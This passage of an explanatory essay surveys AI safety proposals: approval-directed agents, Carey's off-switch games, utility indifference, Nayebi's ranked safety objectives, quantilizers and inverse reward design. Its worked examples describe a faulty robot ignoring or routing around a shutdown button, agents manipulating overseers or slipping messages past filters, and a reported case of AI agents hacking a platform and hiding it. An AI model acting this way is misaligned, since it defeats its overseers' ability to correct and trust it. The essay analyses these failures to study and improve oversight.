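The assistant buys ticket A, departing from its learned utility function. It thinks the traveller would probably have preferred ticket B, but the traveller might object strongly to B and could gain only a little from it. The assistant would buy ticket B only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that the traveller would not mind.

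The assistant could also ask the traveller. If the traveller would rate a short message explaining the choice at 0.95, whichever way they feel about the scan, asking is better than buying either ticket.

The choice depends on the 30 per cent figure, which has to come from knowledge outside the earlier bookings. An agent that predicted ratings only from its learned utility function would predict a higher rating for ticket B and buy it. An IRL agent with the same outside knowledge might also have avoided ticket B, so it is unclear whether predicting the objection adds anything beyond that knowledge.

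### How well the agent can predict approval

Christiano doubts that an AI's ignorance of what the overseer approves of would be a serious problem. He expects a sophisticated AI to predict approval well, and an AI that couldn't would probably be bad at acting in the world too. He argues that even a weak reasoner can learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him.

AI systems can already predict what evaluators want. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's remark that these systems adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. Christiano meant this as a warning, since a system that can tell what will please an evaluator can use that knowledge to pass tests.

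Some predictions are also much easier than others. In a later essay, *Act-based agents*, Christiano points out that an agent needs only a very vague understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. It needs to know much more to guess whether a particular traveller would mind sending a passport scan to a reseller. The argument is therefore strongest for catastrophic actions, which nearly everyone would reject, and weaker for everyday departures, where people differ.

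The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that an agent would predict approval correctly even in easy cases. In Christiano's account of the objection, an agent might learn the rule that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but have a slightly wrong idea of utility. It could then find an action that scores extremely well by that measure but kills the users, and predict that they would approve of it.

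This is a problem for the argument that approval-seeking can build on IRL. An agent needs almost no approval data if it assumes that the overseer approves of actions that lead to desired outcomes, but that assumption is very close to the rule Yudkowsky describes. An agent that relies on it completely will predict approval for every action that its learned utility function wrongly favors. To catch such a mistake, the agent needs other evidence about approval and must let that evidence outweigh the assumption.

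Christiano is not persuaded by the objection. He says that to a human, the prediction that people would endorse an action that leaves them dead is comically bad, and he thinks a machine could fairly easily notice that it is wrong or at least uncertain. In the case of killing, this seems right for a system that has learned from a large amount of human writing, because it has plenty of direct evidence about how people regard being killed and does not have to deduce their attitude from a theory of utility. It has less evidence when an action is new or its harm is hard to describe.

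### Judging an action with what the agent knows

Christiano prefers having people rate actions rather than outcomes mainly because it requires much less of them. To say how good a possible future is, a person might have to evaluate billions of years of history in societies unlike any that exist. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he argues that an overseer guiding an AI system's choice of action needs to know everything the system knows, "and nothing more."

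He illustrates this with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. An overseer who wanted to reward only the correct choice would have to find out where the diamond is. But suppose the agent's evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that the diamond is in box A. An overseer who had the same evidence and thought about it at least as long would also favour box A. The agent would then predict a higher rating for box A and choose it, which is the best choice it could make given its evidence.

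Similarly, the traveller needs to know what the assistant knows about the risk of the reseller misusing the passport scan, such as whether it has leaked customers' documents before. They can rate ticket B without knowing whether the misuse will happen.

A modest standard also avoids some odd results of long reflection. Christiano notes that someone who imagined thinking for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or conclude that they were living in a simulation. He would rather ask what a person would say after a few hours at their desk under normal conditions.

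However, even an overseer more intelligent than the agent can find it difficult to know what the agent knows. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives the example of an agent that must fill in part of a Sudoku grid with numbers that fit some solution of the whole puzzle. The agent solves the puzzle and hands over a few of its numbers. The overseer can also solve the puzzle, but may find a different solution from the agent's and then be unable to tell whether the agent's numbers belong to a valid one.

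The agent could settle the question by showing its full solution, and an overseer can reward it for doing so. *Informed oversight* gives a harder example, a picture of a cat that may contain a hidden message. The agent could prove that a message is there by revealing it, but it has no short way to prove that there isn't one. An overseer who cannot tell the two kinds of picture apart has to rate them the same. Similarly, when the travel assistant reports that it found nothing wrong with a reseller, the traveller cannot easily check how hard the assistant looked.

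### What happens when the agent is wrong

An agent with a mistaken goal has a reason to resist correction, since correction would interfere with the goal. Christiano argues that mistakes about approval are usually milder. Suppose Hugh is apathetic and evaluates actions only superficially. The agent would do its job carelessly rather than pursue a distorted version of his values with great determination, and Hugh would soon notice.

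Designers of an approval-directed agent also commit to very little in advance. If a utility function has no term for passport scans, an agent that maximises it has no reason to add one. In an unforeseen situation, an approval-directed agent does what it predicts the overseer would most approve of, which may include changing how it reasons.

In *Act-based agents*, Christiano compares the right behaviour to a target surrounded by a huge crater of behaviour that is good enough. An agent anywhere in the crater will, for example, ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which leads it towards the target over time. In a comment on the essay, Ryan Carey agrees that this may hold for the kinds of actions people normally take. He doubts that it holds for an agent that searches for the action with the highest predicted rating, because the search may find extreme actions for which the prediction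 is badly wrong.

Many errors about approval are also worse than carelessness but short of catastrophe. If the travel assistant overestimates how relaxed the traveller is about their documents, it will send the scan rather than do nothing. The traveller can correct the assistant afterwards but cannot get the document back, so noticing and fixing errors helps most when actions are reversible.

Christiano's protection against deeper misunderstandings is that asking Hugh is also an action, so Hugh can approve of it. He adds that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even if Arthur knows what Hugh wants. Arthur will then also ask when he wrongly believes he knows.

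This differs from the off-switch game, in which a robot that is certain what its action is worth gains nothing by waiting for a human who might make a mistake. An approval-directed agent can be certain that the traveller wants ticket B and still ask, because it predicts that the traveller would disapprove of sending the scan without permission. The same applies to shutting down. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano considers an agent that has strong instructions to turn itself off but believes it could serve its users better by continuing to run. The agent shuts down if the users would rate shutting down highest.

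Whether the assistant asks still depends on a prediction. If it wrongly thinks the traveller hates interruptions, it might rate the question at 0.6 and skip it. A few ordinary interactions can correct that mistake about how the traveller feels about messages, but the assistant might not discover a mistake about the passport scan until the harm was done.

### How to rate a risky action

The rule depends on what the overseer's numbers mean, and an obvious way of assigning them leads to reckless behaviour. In Christiano's example, an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and that Hugh, the overseer, knows for certain whether it will hold. Suppose Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else. Crossing is best if the bridge holds, and a detour is best if it doesn't.

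| How Hugh rates | Action | Bridge holds (0.99) | Bridge collapses (0.01) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| All or nothing | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| By how good the result is | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| By how good the result is | Detour | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

With all-or-nothing ratings, an unnecessary detour scores as low as a collapse, so the agent chooses the action most likely to be best, which is to cross.

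One solution is for the ratings to reflect how good each result is. If an unnecessary detour is only slightly worse than a safe crossing, Hugh might rate the detour 0.995. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent now takes the detour. The other solution is for Hugh to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time, and to rate crossing highly only if the agent knew the bridge was safe. Christiano recommends doing both.

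All-or-nothing ratings would have changed the travel assistant's choice as well. Ticket B has a 0.7 probability of being the better purchase, so it would have scored 0.7 and ticket A 0.3, and the assistant would have sent the scan.

Rating by results requires some precision from the overseer. With a safe crossing rated 1 and a collapse rated 0, the agent takes the detour whenever the detour's rating is higher than the probability that the bridge holds. If a collapse is ten thousand times as bad as the delay, the correct rating for the detour is 0.9999. If the overseer rounded this down to 0.99, the agent would cross at a 0.5 per cent risk of collapse, even though the expected loss would be fifty times as bad as the delay. Few people can reliably tell 0.99 from 0.9999 when rating something, so the other solution is more important where the possible harm is very large.

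### An agent limited by its overseer

An approval-directed agent takes an action only if the action looks good to both the agent and the overseer. Christiano concludes that the ability of the weaker of the two limits the quality of the agent's decisions. A brilliant agent with an ordinary overseer may make many decisions, but they will be ordinary ones.

IRL seems to offer a way past this limit. An IRL algorithm can treat human behaviour as partly rational and partly mistaken, discard the mistakes, and pursue the same goals with better planning. The robot in Milli and colleagues' simulations did this when it corrected its owner's bad orders. Christiano finds the idea appealing but thinks it is unclear whether it can work for agents much more capable than people. The approach requires a behavioural model that correctly separates what people want from the mistakes they make.

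His own answer is that the overseer in the rule can be far more capable than a busy person. Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so he can oversee many agents at once and think about each decision for longer than would be practical if he had to make it himself. Besides final choices, he can judge small steps, such as a chess program's decisions about which lines of play to explore. A program that makes many small decisions, each of which Hugh would endorse after careful thought, could play much better than he does.

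In *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, Christiano defines an action's rating as what Hugh would say if someone asked him about it, and lets Hugh consult Arthur, the agent, before he answers. Hugh also oversees the copy of Arthur that advises him, and can consult another copy while doing so. Each time Arthur improves, the team that judges him improves too and can then train a better Arthur.

A travel assistant might start by helping its user compare prices. A later version could look up a reseller's history while the user considers a booking, so that the user's ratings would reflect risks they could not have found alone. Christiano expects this process to continue until technology, rather than the overseer, sets the limit. In *Act-based agents* he says the user need not be quite as intelligent as the system, and that it would be fine for a person to take days to evaluate a decision the system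 made in seconds.

The process could go wrong at any stage. If one version of the assistant has a blind spot, such as trusting every reseller with a professional website, the user it advises may share it when rating the next version. Christiano hopes that gradual changes are more predictable than sudden ones, and that increasingly capable assistants will help people make each one safely.

### From a thought experiment to a training procedure

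In an early essay, Christiano assumed that the agent would predict approval in some understandable way. He doubted that designers could get an approval-directed agent by searching blindly through possible programs and keeping those that behaved well, because a program that earned approval in tests might have different aims in general. He later changed his mind, and *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a version that uses standard reinforcement learning. He emphasises that programmers could write the code immediately, although it would not work very well.

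The procedure uses two learning systems, one that proposes actions and one that criticises them:

1. The proposer suggests an action. With a probability of 99 per cent, the system carries it out immediately.
2. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, the critic decides whether to challenge the action. If it does not, the system carries out the action and the critic scores 0.
3. If the critic challenges the action, a human operator reviews it with the help of other approval-directed agents. These helpers never skip the critic's check.
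4. The operator gives the proposer +1 or −1 for the quality of the action, and gives the critic +1 or −1 for whether the challenge was appropriate.
5. The system drops the action and asks the proposer for a new one.

The scores encourage the critic to challenge an action only when it thinks the operator is more likely than not to agree, since a challenge with an even chance of success has the same expected score as silence. They also keep the operator's workload small. Out of 10,000 actions, about 100 reach the critic, and the operator sees only those the critic challenges.

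The other 9,900 go ahead unchecked. The procedure therefore protects people mainly by training the proposer to suggest good actions, and only occasionally by stopping a bad one. If a travel assistant built this way had not yet learned about passport scans, it would almost certainly send the first one. Its designers could have the critic check every irreversible action, as it does for the operator's helpers, but this would mean more delays and more work for the operator.

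Christiano would consider the approach successful if an approval-directed agent could do any task that an AI can do, without using many more resources than usual and consistently with the operator's preferences. In *Concrete approval-directed agents* he says this depends on three hopes: that the system is nearly as good at explaining its choices as at making them, that the operator can judge those explanations as well as the assisting agents could, and that the system cannot learn to undermine the evaluation.

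He expected the need for explanations to reduce performance. For example, it is easier to train a drone by rewarding it for flying well than to train it to explain to a person why a particular motor command was right. He did not think an early version would match the best systems in most fields.

Christiano also withdrew one of his safeguards. Earlier versions of the proposal passed the learning systems' output through a slightly less intelligent filter before the operator saw it. He later thought that the more capable systems might implicitly communicate with the filter, in which case its limited intelligence would guarantee nothing. He wrote that this "may serve as a bad omen of surprises to come."

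Such surprises could include a system that manipulates its overseer into approving. Training methods such as MONA, discussed on the podcast AXRP (2025), aim to discourage this kind of behaviour. For the long term, Christiano suggested that overseers approve or disapprove of the agent's thinking as well as its actions. An overseer who could see that an agent was searching for flaws in the rating system would disapprove of the search itself. He regarded it as an open question whether designers could organise a capable agent this way.

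Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, keeps approval-direction but rejects Christiano's route to it. That route developed into iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which a person with AI assistants trains a more capable assistant and then repeats the process. Byrnes doubts that any algorithm of this kind would work very well. He also identifies two difficulties for any approval-directed agent. An agent that evaluates millions of plans has to use a learned stand-in for its overseer, and the stand-in's judgments may differ from the real person's. The overseer may also be unable to judge the agent's most advanced ideas, such as a concept in nanotechnology that no human has heard of.

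Byrnes thinks human pride shows that a capable mind can work in something like the intended way. Someone who admires an honest friend, and takes pride in being honest too, will tend to reject a plan to win the friend's praise by deceit. The plan might succeed, but when they consider it now, they imagine the friend being appalled by it. Byrnes says he does not know whether this could lead to a safe design for AI.

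Christiano has become less hopeful about AI safety in general. In 2014 he was "cautiously optimistic" that approval-directed agents could be as useful as goal-directed ones. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, described the message of his November 2026 lecture on the alignment problem as chilling and the time left to make AI safe as rapidly shrinking. In an interview the same month, published by Patel (2026) as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano said that better ways of grading AI systems' behaviour would help for the next few generations of models, but he did not think any single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

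## Third view: place fixed limits on what the agent may do with its estimate

An uncertain agent may ask the traveller before sending the passport scan because it suspects they might mind, while an approval-directed agent may ask because it predicts they would want to be asked. Either agent will send the scan without asking if it is wrong about what the traveller wants, so some researchers want protections that work even when the agent is badly mistaken about people. For example, a travel company could build its software so that no identity document leaves the traveller's phone until they press a button, however sure the assistant is that they would agree.

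Carey argues for such protections because designers make mistakes. The theorems about assistance games apply to an agent whose uncertainty covers everything that could matter. No computer can reason about every possible world and set of values, so designers will rely on approximations, all of which would have to be free of bugs and misunderstandings. Operators need a shutdown button most when something else has already gone wrong. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button."

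### A robot with a sign error

Carey supports the argument with a series of small games. In each one, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human gives an order, and the robot uses IRL to update its beliefs about θ before choosing for itself.

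There is a 10 per cent chance that the robot's reward function contains a sign error. A robot with this error values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, the value of the safe action, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The robot is uncertain about θ, as the Berkeley researchers recommend, and it learns from orders. But an order can only change its beliefs about θ, and the risky action looks better to it at either value of θ.

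The sign error and θ = 1 occur together 5 per cent of the time, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the remaining cases add at most 1.9, and the human loses on average whatever policy they follow. With the best possible orders, the expected value is −1.05.

Carey then adds a shutdown button that the human can press after the robot has set out on the risky path but before any harm occurs. Shutting down is worth 0. The table shows what happens in different versions of the game.

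| Version of the game | What a faulty robot does when θ = 1 | Can the human gain on average? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the button | Ignores it | No |
| The designers hard-code shutdown | Stops | Yes |
| Hard-coded shutdown, but the robot can go round the button | Goes round it | No |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Stops, as does a working robot | No |
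| As above, with compensation for shutting down, and going round costs a little | Stops | Yes |
| As above, with compensation for shutting down, and going round pays a little | Goes round it | No |

Hard-coding works because the faulty reward function no longer controls the decision. The human can order the safe action and then order a shutdown. A working robot takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one starts on the risky path but stops when ordered to shut down, so the expected value is 0.9. If the human lets the robot continue when θ is 0, the expected value rises to 1.45.

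This protection fails if the robot can reach the same outcome by a route that avoids the button. The robot knows that the human's orders are slightly unpredictable and that it must obey a shutdown order once it reaches the button. It therefore avoids the button, since that is the only reliable way to avoid being stopped, and the expected loss is again 2.5.

### Paying the robot to shut down

One possible remedy is to give the robot a large reward for shutting down. The designers don't know which robots are faulty, so they have to offer the reward to all of them. A working robot then shuts down too, and the human gets nothing.

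Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, is a more careful version of this idea. The robot receives as much utility for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing, so it has no reason to seek or avoid shutdown. Carey tests a simple form in which the designers set this compensation to the utility the robot expects once it has reached the button.

A faulty robot then goes to the button if the other route is slightly worse. But the other route might be slightly better, for example because the robot can use the button's parts or computing resources for something else. The robot then goes round the button, and the human again loses on average. A robot that could remove its own shutdown mechanism, or build a successor without one, would face the same choice.

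The designers could instead make the robot exactly indifferent between being shut down and avoiding shutdown, but its preferences would then often not determine what it does. If the designers told it to break ties by obeying the human, it would obey every order whenever shutdown was possible, because it would always face a tie then. The designers would lose the autonomy they wanted the robot to have. Carey does not solve this problem.

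Carey suggested a shutdown module that is small enough for engineers to verify and can override everything else. The rest of the system should have no incentive to damage or bypass it, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the reward function, the prior or the list of actions is wrong. Carey thought such a system was feasible but did not design one.

A similar sign error in an approval-directed agent's model of approval would make the agent predict the highest ratings for whatever its overseer most disliked, which could include disabling the switch. Christiano's safeguard of asking the overseer when the stakes are high would not help, because the agent asks only if it predicts that the overseer would approve of the question.

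### Letting the agent depart only towards caution

A designer can limit how an agent departs from its learned utility function. If the agent predicts an objection, it may decline, ask or stop, but it may not substitute another action of its own choosing. The travel assistant could ask about ticket B or buy nothing. It could not do what the approval-directed assistant did and buy ticket A without permission, because that would spend another 150 of the traveller's money based on a guess.

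The rule limits the damage from false alarms. Suppose the learned utility function recommends 1,000 bookings, of which 20 would harm the traveller. The assistant correctly predicts an objection to 14 of the harmful bookings and wrongly predicts one to 50 harmless bookings. The traveller answers 64 questions and suffers 6 harmful bookings instead of 20. With worse predictions, the traveller would answer more questions or suffer more of the 20 harmful bookings, but would not suffer any new ones. An agent that could switch to any booking might add harmful ones that the utility function did not recommend.

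This reasoning assumes that doing nothing is safe. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, states a similar assumption, called Caution, that switching the agent off at the start is worth at least zero on average. But stopping partway through a task can be unsafe. An assistant that stops after buying the outward flight may leave the traveller with no way home, and a self-driving car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. Designers therefore have to work out in advance how the agent can stop safely at each stage.

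The rule also prevents some useful actions. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game, it would rule out the best strategy, which sometimes involves acting without asking. The rule cannot correct an estimate that leads the agent to do too little, either. If an airline cancels a flight at two in the morning, the assistant may predict that its sleeping user would be furious to lose the last seat on the next one. But if its utility function does not favor buying the seat, the assistant can only send a message and wait.

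### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi instead gives the agent separate objectives and ranks safety above the task. Developers commonly train language models on a single learned score that combines usefulness with every safety rule, so a large enough gain in usefulness can outweigh a rule. Nayebi also proves that no single reward of the ordinary kind makes an agent accept correction in every environment. The agent will resist shutdown if continuing gives more reward, and it has a reason to rewrite its own reward if it can set a higher number.

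Nayebi's agent has five objectives, in this order of priority:

| Objective | How the agent scores |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off |
| Access to the off switch | 0 if the expected chance that the switch works stays the same, and less if it changes |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, −1 otherwise |
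| Reversibility | 0 if the action leaves a set of other goals as achievable as before, falling to −1 as it affects them more |
| The task | The ordinary utility of the result, between −B and B |

The agent multiplies each score by a weight and maximises the total. Because the total is a single number, the ranking works only if the weights are far enough apart. With weights of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 1, and B equal to 1, acting without approval lowers the total by 80 compared with waiting. In Nayebi's calculation, the agent could gain back at most 40 from truthfulness, 10 from reversibility and 2 from the task, so its total would still be 28 lower than if it had waited.

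Nayebi's first theorem covers a single decision. With suitable weights, the best policy is always to wait for approval, leave the off switch alone, tell the truth and avoid irreversible steps, and to pursue the task only within those limits. The robot in the off-switch game waits only if it expects the human's judgement to be useful, but Nayebi's agent always waits, even when the human makes mistakes or knows less than it does.

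An agent that waits does not necessarily benefit the human. Nayebi proves that accepting correction and producing a good result are logically independent. To guarantee that the human is no worse off on average, Nayebi also assumes Vigilance, meaning that the human refuses every proposal that, given what they know, looks worse than doing nothing. A traveller who approves proposals without reading them could let even a perfectly deferential assistant send their passport scan to a criminal.

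In Carey's games, the sign error would affect only the lowest-ranked objective. A faulty agent would still want to take the risky action, but it would wait for approval and the human would refuse. It would not bypass the button either, since that would reduce the human's access to the switch. But an equally serious error in the deference objective would be worse than before, because the agent would give that objective the highest weight.

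The second theorem allows for smaller errors. Suppose the agent's estimate of its total score is never wrong by more than ε_model, and its policy falls short of the best one by at most ε_ctrl. The probability that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or takes an irreversible step is then limited:

Pr(failure) ≤ C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃

Each of the three Δs is a safety margin, the least that the agent loses by breaking the rule on deference, truthfulness or reversibility, respectively. With the weights above, the first two margins are 28 each. If an irreversible step lowers the reversibility score by at least 0.5, the third margin is 3, and C is about 0.4. When both errors are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 2 per cent.

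That requires great accuracy, because the total score can lie anywhere from −101 to 61. If both errors were 1, which is less than 1 per cent of that range, the limit would exceed 100 per cent and guarantee nothing. Nayebi's abstract describes the errors as mean-squared, which is a kind of average, but the theorem assumes the estimate is accurate in every possible situation. Training usually makes a model accurate on average over cases like those in its data. A truthfulness score that was badly wrong in one rare situation could do well on average and still violate the theorem's assumption.

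Nayebi acknowledges that the remaining difficulty is learning accurate objectives from data that cover enough cases. This is the original problem of an approximate utility function, but it now applies to narrower questions. Some of these are much easier to answer than what a traveller values. For instance, ordinary software can record whether an assistant waited for approval, without any learning.

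The third theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents with the same objectives, but only under a very restrictive condition. Each safety margin must be greater than 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and S is the sum of the five weights, with the task's weight multiplied by B. The smallest margin is less than a fifth of S, because the four safety weights alone must add up to at least five times that margin. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/11.

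Such an agent values a reward one step ahead at less than a tenth of the same reward now. Some training methods deliberately shorten an agent's planning horizon, but few useful agents could be this short-sighted. Discount factors close to 1 are common in reinforcement learning. The upper bound on the probability of failure also grows more than elevenfold with each extra round. The theorem therefore offers little reassurance about an assistant that plans a whole trip.

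Nayebi also considers what happens if an attacker overwrites the agent's objectives. No general procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules, because such a procedure could also solve the halting problem, which no program can do in every case. Inspectors can test efficiently for violations within a fixed number of steps, but finding none doesn't rule out later violations.

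### Staying close to trusted behaviour

A quantilizer is an agent that uses its learned utility function only to choose among actions a trusted source might have taken anyway. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action may cause a crash, while people trading normally almost never do.

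The designers start with a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by estimated utility, keeps the best ones until they account for a fraction q of the total probability, and picks at random among them in proportion to their original probabilities. If q is 1, the agent imitates the original distribution. As q approaches 0, it comes closer to choosing the action with the highest estimated utility.

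Keeping only a fraction q of the probability makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before:

probability under the quantilizer ≤ probability under the trusted distribution / q

Suppose the trusted source would cause a particular disaster one time in a million. An agent that picks from the top 1 per cent of actions multiplies that probability by at most 100, so the risk is at most one in 10,000. Expected harm also rises by a factor of at most 100. Taylor shows that quantilization is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way.

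The limit holds however wrong the utility function is. Suppose the trusted source in Carey's first game is the human, who wrongly picks the risky action 0.5 per cent of the time when θ is 1. A faulty robot that picked from the top 10 per cent of actions would then take the risky action 5 per cent of the time instead of always. Its expected loss from the disaster would fall from 2.5 to 0.125, even without a shutdown button.

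The amount of protection depends on the trusted distribution. If human travel agents send passport scans to unknown resellers in one booking in 1,000, an assistant that picks from the top 1 per cent could do so in one booking in ten. This could easily happen, because tickets that involve a scan are cheap and would rank near the top. MIRI notes that quantilizers also perform badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

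This approach is also weak when the agent makes repeated decisions. Suppose a fraud takes three unusual steps, each of which a trusted person would take 1 per cent of the time. That person would take all three once in a million times. If each step ranked highest when it came up, an agent that picked from the top 1 per cent every time would take all three with certainty. Picking once from a distribution over complete plans would limit the increase to a factor of 100, but the designers would need to know how likely a trusted person is to follow each plan.

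A quantilizer may also avoid a problem with agents that aim only for a good enough result. Such an agent might build a second AI that pursues the goal without restraint, since that would be an effective way to reach it. A quantilizer would rarely do this if the trusted source rarely would. For the same reason, it would seldom find a valuable solution that few people would have tried.

### Planning for the worst plausible preferences

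An agent can also be cautious by planning for the worst of the utility functions it considers plausible. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) applies this idea to reward functions that people write by hand. A designer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind, so the agent treats it as evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations and infers which true reward functions could have led the designer to write it.

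In their example, a designer has a robot drive to a target across grass and dirt, and never thinks about lava. The written reward function produces good behaviour on the training maps whatever its weight for lava, because those maps contain none. The robot therefore remains very unsure how bad lava is. When it meets lava on a new map, it takes the path whose result is best under the least favourable plausible reward function:

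chosen plan = the plan that maximises the minimum of its utility over the plausible functions

The robot goes around the lava if one of those functions penalizes lava heavily enough. In simulations, this method avoided lava much more reliably than following the written reward function literally.

The travel assistant could treat the passport scan the same way. Suppose it adds to its list of features a penalty for sending a scan. None of the earlier bookings involved a scan, so it cannot infer the size of the penalty from them. It gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to penalties of 0, 1 and 5.

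| | No penalty (0.7) | Penalty of 1 (0.2) | Penalty of 5 (0.1) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Ticket B | −6.5 | −7.5 | −11.5 | −7.2 | −11.5 |

An assistant that goes by the average buys ticket B, while a pessimistic one buys ticket A. Ticket A is 90 per cent likely to be the worse choice for this traveller, but it rules out the largest loss. If the assistant could ask the traveller, it could use the worst case only to decide when a question was worth asking. This would combine pessimism with the rule that an assistant may depart from its estimate only towards caution.

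Pessimism relies on the agent's own inference more than the other limits do. If the list of features has no entry for the scan, every plausible utility function favours ticket B, including the worst. Pessimism would not help the faulty robot in Carey's games either. The sign error makes the risky action appear to be worth at least 2 even in the worst case, so the robot still takes it.

If the list is too long, however, the assistant would reject nearly everything unfamiliar, because any new airline, terminal or type of aircraft might carry a large penalty that no past booking has ruled out. Worst cases are also comparable only if the utility functions share a reference point, since adding a constant to a function changes its worst score without changing the preferences it describes. *Inverse Reward Design* deals with this by comparing plans with a reference such as typical behaviour on the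 training maps.

### How much autonomy the limits cost

A fixed limit sometimes stops an agent that is right, as when a self-driving car must let a toddler switch it off. Designers who impose limits therefore give up some of the benefit of a capable agent.

Carey's game with hard-coded shutdown allows a rough comparison of the risks. Let p be the probability that the robot is faulty, and let e be the probability that the human wrongly stops it when the risky action would have been worth 2. A faulty robot without the button loses 50 half the time, so the button saves 25p on average. Each wrongful stop forfeits 2, and the occasion for one arises half the time, so these stops cost e. If the human always stops the robot when θ is 1, the gain from having the button is:

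gain = 25p − e

When p is 10 per cent, the button is worth having even if the human stops every good action. When p is 1 per cent, it is worth having only if the human wrongly stops fewer than a quarter of good actions, and when p is one in 10,000, the limit falls to 0.25 per cent. With the toddler's switch, p is small and e is large. Designers of a new and very capable system have much less reason to think that p is small, and the possible loss may be far greater than 50.

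A reliable button also has no drawback when nobody presses it, but a rule that requires approval for every action uses up the human's attention. A traveller who has to approve each search and click will soon stop reading the requests, and Nayebi's assumption of Vigilance will fail. It would make more sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as making payments and releasing documents. The assistant could then compare tickets freely, and the traveller would see few enough requests to consider each one.

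### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the models must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways that people can understand. They must also count any violation of the code as a failure, a rule Microsoft included because of concern that an AI system might go to dangerous lengths to complete a task. Under this rule, as under Nayebi's ranking, success at the task cannot make up for breaking a safety rule.

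*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft code intended to guide development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said the code was urgently needed after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face in July and sometimes tried to hide what they had done. Microsoft invited public comments for six weeks, and Suleyman said the company would then use the code to train its models.

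A model that learns such a code through training may learn it imperfectly, just as it may learn people's preferences imperfectly. It might accept shutdown in every situation its trainers tested and still resist in one they had not thought of. The code therefore cannot replace the separate shutdown module that Carey recommends, which would have to work even if the model had learned the wrong rule.

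## How far an inferred utility function can be from what people want

An agent that stays uncertain about people's preferences can cope with small errors in its estimate, and with errors that shrink as it observes more. If all errors were of these two kinds, designers would have little reason to add approval-seeking or fixed limits. The missing features in Milli and colleagues' simulations and the sign error in Carey's games are errors of neither kind, but in both cases the designers had built the agent wrongly.

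An inferred utility function can be badly wrong even when the list of features is complete and the code has no bugs. The person's behaviour may fit several functions equally well. The agent may make wrong assumptions about how the person chooses or which options they had. Even a mostly accurate function can give bad results if the agent searches hard enough for options that score highly. Some critics deny that people's values fit any single function.

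### Behaviour that fits more than one goal

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the identification problem remains even with unlimited data. Many of the differences between reward functions that fit the same behaviour are harmless, such as a constant added to every utility, but others can prevent a person from getting what they want.

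Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example in which a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order. The robot doesn't know which shape the person wants.

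The robot uses ordinary IRL, so it assumes that the person acts as if building alone. It also assumes that the person never makes a mistake. Someone who wants the wide shape would then always put the third block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape could start with either position, so the robot gives each a probability of one half. If b is the robot's prior probability for the wide shape, then after it sees a block at the side,

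Pr(wide | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this value an inference ceiling, because no action by the person can raise the robot's probability for the wide shape above it. With a prior of 1/4, the ceiling is 0.4. The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it completes that shape by putting the last block on top. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot's probability for the tall shape rises to 1, and it completes the tall shape by adding the side block. Whenever the prior is below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2, and a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it.

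The ceiling applies to a single action, so an agent that observes several actions may get past it. Suppose an airline and a reseller charge the same price. A traveller who worries about their passport always books with the airline, while one who doesn't worry picks between the two at random. An assistant that initially gives a 25 per cent probability that the traveller is worried would raise it to 40 per cent after one airline booking, 57 per cent after two and 91 per cent after five. But if both kinds of traveller behaved identically, the assistant could not tell them apart however many bookings it observed.

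### Reading actions as signals

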